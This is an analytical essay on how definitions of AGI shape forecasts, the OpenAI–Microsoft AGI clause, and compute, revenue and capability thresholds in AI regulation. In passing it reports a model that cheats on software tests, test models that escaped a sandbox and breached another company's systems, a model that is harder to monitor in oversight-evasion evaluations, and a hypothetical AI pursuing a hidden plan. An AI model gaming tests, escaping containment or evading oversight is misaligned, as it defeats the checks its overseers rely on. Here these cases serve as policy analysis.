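AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked a separate group of 774 about full automation of labour, which arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. It told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

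Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents probably don't explain the 69-year gap.

AI Impacts got these dates by asking each person for three pairs of a year and a probability and fitting a curve to them. It then averaged everyone's curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

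The gap has appeared in every round. The 2016 figure for full automation, 122 years away, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The latest figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
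| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is odd because a job is more or less a collection of tasks. If machines could do every task better than people, they could presumably do every job too. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only respondents who got the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the others may have allowed for wars or bans. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have overlooked the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers actually replacing everyone.

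The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

The jobs respondents named are some evidence about which explanation is right. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. If respondents had mainly been worried about physical work, one would expect them to name more manual jobs, such as plumbing, and fewer programming jobs. Many seem to have thought of jobs like their own, which supports the idea that examples made them more cautious.

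In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi suspects that respondents chose not to think very hard. He asks whether they really expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, for generations before it can take over the remaining jobs. If he is right, the gap is better evidence of unstable answers than of the definition's effect.

Another result from the 2023 survey suggests that the forecasts are unstable. Half of the respondents gave the year when HLMI would reach a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive by a stated year. The first group put HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so neither its definition nor the respondents' knowledge of AI can easily explain the difference.

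*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a cleaner comparison, because the same people gave forecasts for two clearly different thresholds. The survey, conducted at three AI conferences in 2018, asked when AI could automate various shares of the tasks that people do for pay. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of these tasks, and gave a 50% chance that it could automate 90% within 25 years and the same chance for 99% within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore doubled the forecast. A definition that requires all human work can have a much later date than one that requires most of it, even if the forecaster expects the same rate of progress.

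### Have the researchers been too cautious?

The HLMI date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024 while the definition stayed the same, so the shift reflects a change of opinion about the speed of progress. The 2042 figure comes from answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 but didn't publish until September 2026. According to Portfolio, only 10% of the people invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those who replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers and those companies now publish less.

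Some of the 2023 respondents' other forecasts already look too late. They put AI 27 years away from solving long-standing problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. If the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge is right, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within about three years of the survey, with a mathematician's help. The respondents also put AI 19 years away from researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper. That forecast has held up better so far, since reviewers clearly rejected both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

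### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus also has two questions that people often quote as forecasts of AGI. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The criteria are much more specific than the names:

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test hard enough for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
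| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% at working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American school exam | Average 90% on an exam covering dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Programming | None | Solve 90% of interview-level problems at the first attempt |
| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |
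| Median date | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* requires a single system that can be applied to many problems, so a combination of four specialised programs wouldn't qualify. Someone has to demonstrate the system, or its developers have to credibly claim that it could meet the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

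The four years between the two dates are probably due mostly to the two-hour interrogation and the car assembly, which are harder than the exams language models already do well on. The close-collaborator definition requires neither, so the economist could have an excellent research partner years before an AI could assemble the car.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later even though AI has improved. The Metaculus median was October 2026 or October 2027 in copies of the page from around the beginning of 2025, and 23 June 2028 in the copy from June 2026. This may be partly because nobody has much incentive to run the tests, since the Loebner Prize no longer takes place and companies have newer benchmarks to advertise. The forecast is therefore partly about when someone will bother to demonstrate the result. Some forecasters may also respond to the phrase "general AI" more than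 to the criteria.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

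The condition makes the forecast date earlier. A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI an 80% × 50% = 40% chance by 2050, so her unconditional 50% date would be later.

The survey's wording adds another complication, because respondents are predicting what a panel will think. The comments on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describe a correction to an earlier report for this reason. The Institute had presented a result as the probability that AI would progress rapidly, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say it had done so.

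The Institute also asked different groups when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Experts gave a median of 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. These groups were forecasting the same event, so the nine-year spread comes mostly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

METR's trend suggests an even earlier date. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in tests from March 2026, less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. At 207 days per doubling, close to the seven months METR found for models since 2019, the horizon would reach eight hours in December 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later, METR added Mythos Preview, whose horizon was already most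 of the way to that forecast.

### Jobs, coders and automated researchers

Other forecasts use standards closer to the work that AI companies do. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI. Two people could agree about the technology and still give dates a decade apart if one of them means the date when AI is doing the jobs, rather than the date when it is able to.

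The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful for programming that an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028, down from late 2029 three months earlier. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that target doesn't indicate how likely the company thinks it is to succeed.

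*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) comes closest to the close-collaborator definition in project length. It reports that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations cover only one field, AI research.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey that used a looser definition of AGI. The website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. "A wide range" of tasks is a far lower standard than "every task". About 22% thought such a system already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is small, and these researchers answered almost two years after those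 in the AI Impacts survey, so the definition isn't the only difference.

| Event | Date | Condition or limit | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks | 66% say already here or within five years | 103 respondents | Researchers in the Cybernews survey, October 2026 |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target | OpenAI |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 | One person's median | Kokotajlo, April 2026 |
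| AI automates months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue | Extrapolations published in September 2026 |
| Weakly general AI | August 2028 | One system meets four criteria | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | METR's benchmark | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute |
| First general AI system | October 2032 | Includes a robotics test | Metaculus, July 2026 |
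| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Ability, not employment | Alexander, June 2026 |
| HLMI | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption | AI researchers, December 2024 |
| AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute |
| Full automation of labour | 2098 | Feasibility, not adoption | AI researchers, December 2024 |

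The table's rows differ in both the event and the forecaster, so the 70-year range doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone. The early rows have the narrowest events and mostly come from people who work at AI companies or follow them closely. If the same people had forecast every event, the range might be much smaller.

### Extending the trend to a work-year

The time-horizon trend offers another way to get a date. Suppose the event is a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. If the horizon is now *h* hours and doubles every *D* months, then:

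wait = *D* × log₂(2,000 / *h*)

In METR's March 2026 tests, Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, about seven doublings short of a work-year. Its 80% horizon was about 9.3 doublings short. A forecast could instead start from the 40-hour horizon that GPT-6 Astra may have had in September, which is 5.6 doublings short.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours (50%) | From 3.1 hours (80%) | From 40 hours (50%) |
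|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's January estimate for models since 2024) | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | January 2028 |
| 3.6 months (METR's November update) | April 2028 | January 2029 | May 2028 |
| 4 months (Anthropic's rough figure) | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 | July 2028 |
| 207 days (close to the trend since 2019) | Early 2030 | Mid-2031 | Late 2029 |

These dates are illustrations. They depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the doubling time were twice as long, the wait would be too. If the 16-hour starting point were wrong by a factor of four, the date would move by only two doublings, or eight months at four months per doubling.

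The calculation also assumes the trend will continue far beyond the tasks METR has measured. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more. Lee puts GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. That model was released in March 2023, so the rise to 16 hours took about eight doublings in three years. Reaching a work-year would take almost as many more doublings.

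Estimates of the trend can also change quickly. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR calculated in 2025 that AI would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon that starts at 16 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in March 2027, one and a half to four years earlier, even though the definition is the same.

### The same calculation for real work

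A time horizon of one work-year on METR's tests wouldn't make a system a close collaborator, and the tests may not be a good guide to ordinary tasks. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. Naam finds that the time horizon of OpenAI's models on the company's own research, at 80% reliability, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

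OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. One can fit METR's curve to the March rates (23% on tasks of two to four hours, 13% on tasks of four to eight) and again to the October rates (46% and 35%), treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints:

| Horizon on OpenAI's own research | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
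| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | About 2046 |

At 50% reliability, progress on real work was only a little slower than on METR's tests, though it started from a much lower point. At 80% reliability, there was hardly any progress. This would explain how Naam and the people he criticises can look at the same company and see different trends. It also means that someone who wants a dependable collaborator might have to wait 16 years longer than someone who would accept failure half the time.

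These dates are even less certain than those from METR's tests. Each curve is based on only two success rates, and the 80% horizons are far outside the range of tasks used to calculate them. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

### Reasons to expect faster progress

The main argument for a faster trend is that AI now helps build its successors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. It concludes that the leading companies are close to handing over the execution of their research entirely to AI.

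METR tried to measure whether more effort had led to more progress at Anthropic by examining internal data and interviewing staff from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it.

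In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had been more cautious, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic could censor confidential information, and METR says this removed most of the evidence it had found most useful. METR also warns that its index covers easily checked tasks, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence because an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. Halving METR's latest doubling time to allow for the acceleration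 would count some of it twice, because that estimate already draws on models from 2026.

Even a small acceleration matters over seven doublings. They take 28 months at a constant four months each. If each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 21 months, which moves the date from mid-2028 to December 2027. This pattern would produce an infinite horizon after 40 months, so it can't continue indefinitely for real tasks. Still, a system might need fewer new skills to go from one-year to two-year projects than from one-hour to two-hour tasks, because it could already plan and recover from mistakes.

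### Reasons to expect slower progress

If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, seven of them take about 38 months, and the work-year arrives in May 2029. Astral Codex Ten lists several reasons this might happen. Computing power may become scarce in about 2028. Progress may be harder near the top of the human range, because there are fewer examples to train on. Written notes may also be a poor substitute for learning on the job.

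AI's help with research may have limits too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% increase in speed, mostly on ideas that don't work. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were better value than people only on small budgets. The best agent was better value up to $3,300, and the worst wasn't at any budget. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents do well on cheap, simple problems and fall behind as the problems get harder. But the models were from before the summer of 2026, and in later work at Anthropic, METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress there, though it said it wasn't confident about this.

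Companies or governments might also slow development on purpose. Forecasters can't predict that from a trend line, and those who agree about the technology may still disagree about the politics.

### When the choice of definition matters most

The same formula gives the time between meeting one definition of AGI and meeting another. Suppose one person defines AGI by a one-month horizon and another by a work-year, which is 12 times as long, or about 3.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, the second definition is met less than 11 months after the first. The gap is 14 months if each doubling takes four months, and two years if each takes 207 days. At the 19-month doubling time estimated for dependable work at OpenAI, the gap is between five and six years.

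The choice of definition matters less to people who expect rapid progress, because they think AI will soon pass all the thresholds. Kokotajlo might reasonably expect a good coder, a good researcher and a good year-long collaborator to arrive within the same few years. People who expect slow or uneven progress think one of these systems could arrive decades before another, so they need to know which one a forecast is about before they can use its date.

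## What contracts, laws and safety policies depend on the definition?

A company that signs a contract based on a poor definition of AGI can lose billions of dollars. For almost seven years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights that would end or shrink once OpenAI had built AGI. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by tying duties to things that are easier to measure, such as computing power or revenue.

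### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". A system that counted as AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licence, presumably to keep the most powerful systems under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit board. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from that announcement to its apparent end.

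The announcement didn't include a test for AGI. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI left the decision to the board's six members, who would use the Charter's definition. OpenAI could therefore decide when Microsoft lost its rights under the contract. According to Fortune (2025), people saw this as possible leverage for OpenAI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

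Outsiders could also dispute the board's judgement. Fletcher and Khan note that Elon Musk, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, claims GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, those models might have fallen outside Microsoft's licence, even though OpenAI had never declared any of them AGI.

In December 2024, The Information reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies set a financial test for AGI. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to an ordinary economic definition, so a system would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

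This makes sense as a financial arrangement, because it protects investors from losing their rights before they can collect their returns, but it is a bad test of what a system can do. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals built systems that could do every office job, then competed until they charged little more than the cost of electricity. OpenAI might never make $100 billion, in which case its system wouldn't count as AGI.

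The phrase "able to generate" is also unclear. If it meant profits OpenAI had already made, the test would have taken many years to pass. The Decoder noted at the time that OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Even if it then made $20 billion a year, the total wouldn't reach $100 billion until the end of 2033. If the phrase meant future profits, someone would have had to forecast them, and OpenAI would have had a reason to give a higher forecast than Microsoft.

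In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that the companies hadn't disclosed who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI.

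On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. Microsoft posted a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved hadn't changed, but the two companies still didn't publish the definition.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft revised the contract again. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts at least three revisions since the start of 2025, including this one. Neither OpenAI's announcement (2026) nor the terms Microsoft listed on its own site mention AGI or the panel.

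| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Continues until 2030, up to a fixed total |
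| Developers' access to OpenAI's models | Mostly through Microsoft's cloud service until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI | Limits on computing power until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

OpenAI describes the new payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", from which Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies. In September, a reporter asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The full contract isn't public, so the term may still appear in some minor provision.

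Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" 129 days after the contract changed. He also told them he personally thought AGI had arrived. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By September, the claim had no obvious contractual consequences, though the timing doesn't show that Brockman would have been more careful under the old contract.

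Fletcher and Khan argue that a threshold like this can reward delay, vagueness and shifting definitions. In this case, OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by resisting that declaration. A test agreed on in advance would have protected both companies better.

The year-long trial of the close-collaborator definition could have been such a test. With 250 projects per group, the labour would cost about $75 million, which is a lot for a research study but less than 1% of the $13 billion Fortune reported Microsoft had invested. The companies could have set the disputed payments aside until the results came in, but they chose fixed dates, which cost nothing to verify.

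### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains another commitment that depends on AGI. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race that left no time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

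To apply the promise, someone has to decide what AGI is, estimate the rival's chance of building it within two years, and judge whether the rival cares enough about safety. The Charter doesn't specify who should do this. OpenAI can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so even an honest estimate could be badly wrong.

Suppose everyone agreed that AGI meant a time horizon of one work-year, and a safety-conscious rival to OpenAI had a system with a 40-hour horizon in September 2026. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the rival would probably reach AGI by about May 2028, and OpenAI should stop competing, as it promised. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, the rival would reach AGI in late 2029, and OpenAI could keep competing. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's more demanding definition, for which the median expert's date was 2050, the promise might not apply for decades.

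Brockman's claim also raises the question of whether the Charter's promise still applies. If Astra is AGI, the promise has expired, because no rival can now come close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But nobody has shown that Astra meets the Charter's own definition of AGI, so under that definition the promise probably still stands.

Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside for another project. The promise to do so was still in the Charter in June, so OpenAI hadn't formally withdrawn it. But an outsider would have trouble proving that OpenAI had broken it, because almost every condition in it is a matter of opinion.

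A more useful promise would specify what result triggers it and who judges whether that result has occurred. For example, OpenAI could commit to opening talks within a month if an outside panel found that a rival's AI had successfully replaced a human partner in two-week trials. The panel might still make a mistake, but people would know whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

### AGI and "super intelligence" in public policy

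Public bodies can safely use a vague term when nothing has to happen on the day it starts to apply. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee at the Department of Defense, whose work includes preparing policy for AI systems more advanced than existing ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI. The committee has to plan before such systems exist, so nobody needs to certify that they have arrived. The definition here mostly affects what the committee studies, and an overly broad one might only add unnecessary material to a report.

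President Trump and six technology companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. It also doesn't seem to depend on a definition of "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can set these up without first building a superintelligent system. The accord is voluntary, so a court is unlikely to have to rule on what the term means.

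The name matters even less in the talks between the US and China. In September the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. Diplomats can discuss accidents and arrange their next meeting under either name. They would need a shared definition if the two countries agreed to stop AI development at some level of ability, because each would want to know when the other had reached it.

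Aguilera Briones is concerned about governments that import such terms from the companies they regulate. He uses "definitional sovereignty" for a country's capacity to challenge, certify and revise these categories under public accountability. A law that applied to "AGI, as determined by the developer" would give up this capacity entirely, since a company could avoid the law by never announcing that it had built AGI. He adds that AI safety research can proceed without the label, which is also true of much regulation.

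### Computing power, revenue and dangerous abilities

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

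Computing power is a useful trigger because a developer can usually predict it before training begins, so nobody has to wait for the finished model or argue about whether it is intelligent. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI training, to build Astra. If each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would pass 10²⁵ operations in under three days.

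But the amount of training doesn't fully determine what a model can do. With the same training, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed a great deal depending on the harness. A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful as methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, far below the threshold.

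Other laws set thresholds based on the developer's size. Illinois's SB 315 uses revenue, and the strictest duties in California's SB 53, from 2025, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

A revenue threshold spares small companies and university groups the cost of compliance, and accountants can check it. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors might have almost no revenue when it finishes its first model, which would be just as dangerous as the same model built by a large company. Revenue is therefore better for identifying which developers can afford to comply than which systems need regulation.

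OpenAI and Anthropic base their safety frameworks on particular dangerous abilities. Axios describes OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity threshold as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in this category. The company slowed its release to add safety tests and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model's release specifically because of cyber concerns.

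OpenAI changed the release of Astra because of what the model might do to computer systems. The company president's belief that Astra was AGI had no comparable effect. The people deciding on access needed to know about the model's hacking ability, and they would have learned little about that from a judgment on whether it was AGI.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for abilities such as helping people make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached one of these thresholds. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, since proof that a model can help someone build a weapon may come too late.

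The main weakness of these frameworks is that the companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what happens next. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, so that it applied only if the company had a significant lead over its competitors. Ability thresholds can also miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Testing may become harder too. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was more difficult to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight.

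| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (EU AI Act) | Very large models, before anyone has tested them | Efficient smaller models; gains from better harnesses |
| Revenue (Illinois, and California in part) | Companies that can afford to comply | Well-funded start-ups and non-commercial developers |
| Dangerous abilities (OpenAI and Anthropic) | The particular hazards on the list | Hazards that aren't on the list or that tests fail to reveal |
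| A declaration of AGI (Microsoft contract until 2026) | Whatever the declarer chooses to call AGI | Any system whose developer stays silent |

These triggers work better together. A regulator could choose which models to test first based on their computing power, then choose which safeguards to require based on the test results.

### When should outside evaluation be compulsory?

Neither the US nor the EU currently has a rule that reliably ensures independent experts test certain AI systems before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the US review of models before release is voluntary and isn't a form of approval, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

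The government might require evaluation for any system that is AGI. Whether this rule covered Astra would depend on the definition the government chose.

Under the Charter's economic definition, the rule probably wouldn't apply to Astra, because there would be too little evidence that Astra met the definition. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 occupations but only one-off tasks, so even a high score wouldn't show that the system could do whole jobs. The rule would also give the company a reason not to run the tests that might trigger it.

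Under the cognitive profile proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, whether a system needs an evaluation depends on the score that the government picks. At their own threshold of 100%, any system that shared GPT-5's gap in long-term memory storage would be exempt, even if it were the best hacker in the world.

The government could lower the threshold to 50%, which GPT-5 had already passed in 2025 and Astra would almost certainly pass too. But ten of GPT-5's 57 points came from seeing and hearing, so a text-only version would score 47% and fall below the threshold, even though losing an ability like recognising a tune wouldn't make it any worse at breaking into a bank's computers.

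A close-collaborator rule would be the slowest to apply. A year-long trial that began the day OpenAI released Astra wouldn't finish until September 2027. The government could save time by using the two-week version, but that would still test how well the model works as a partner, while the government would be mainly worried about harm.

| Rule for compulsory evaluation | Would it have covered Astra before release? |
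|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Probably not, because nobody had shown this |
| Scores 100% on the cognitive profile | Almost certainly not, unless Astra had closed the memory gap |
| Scores 50% on the cognitive profile | Almost certainly |
| Equals a close collaborator over a year | No, because the trial would still be running |
| Used more than 10²⁵ operations in training | Almost certainly, within days of the start of training |
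| May have reached a critical cyber threshold | Yes, once OpenAI's tests raised the possibility |

A rule for outside evaluation should accept many false alarms, because an unnecessary test costs far less than a missed danger. Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the model were dangerous. It would be worth doing if the chance of danger were more than one in 1,000. Experts might agree that the risk is that high years before they agree that the model is AGI.

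A contract needs a different standard of proof than a safety rule. If a declaration of AGI transfers billions of dollars from one company to another, a false declaration hurts one company as much as a missed one hurts the other. Both would want strong evidence before any money moved, even if it took a year to collect. A definition that takes a year to test could therefore suit the contract but be useless for the safety rule.

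### Would a year-long test come too late?

A safety policy that took effect only once an AI met this definition would come too late for most hazards. If time horizons keep growing at METR's latest rate, a system with a 40-hour horizon is still about 20 months away from a horizon of one work-year. OpenAI has already classified Astra as a critical cyber risk. An attack on a computer network may need only hours or days of skilled work, so the attacker doesn't need an AI that can remember decisions it made months earlier.

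Some dangers also appear before a model is released. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July that models in testing had escaped from a sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software safely, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A rule that applied only to released models wouldn't have covered those tests, and one that took effect only after a year of successful collaboration would have applied even later.

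Some hazards are greater when an AI can carry out long projects. An AI that could run a research programme for months might speed up the development of its successors, and one that could pursue a hidden plan for months would be harder to stop than one that lost track after an afternoon. A regulator worried about these dangers should measure how long a system can keep working towards a goal, and act when the system can do so for a week or a month, so that there is time to respond before it can do so for a year.

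A year-long criterion is better suited to planning for changes in employment. Training compute is a poor guide to whether an accounting firm will need fewer trainees, and a hacking test is a worse one. The firm wants to know whether an AI can learn its clients' habits, notice problems without being asked and save senior staff as much time as a new colleague would. A trial of the close-collaborator definition would measure these things, and the results could be reported separately for accountants, designers and economists.

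Delay also does less damage in workforce planning. In Scott Alexander's forecast, employers may take more than a decade to adopt AI that can already do most knowledge work. If adoption is that slow, a government that learns the result of a trial a year late still has time to change its training programmes. It also has more reason to wait for good evidence, because closing a nursing or accountancy course because of a false alarm could cause a shortage of workers for years.

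Even for employment, the criterion would give no early warning to people who do short jobs. A freelancer who does short projects like those in the Remote Labor Index could lose most of her income to an AI that would be a very poor collaborator over a year. Junior staff could also be affected early if one experienced accountant with a good AI assistant could do the work that used to need three people. A labour ministry would therefore also want to track AI success rates on short jobs and compare them with what employers in each occupation are doing.
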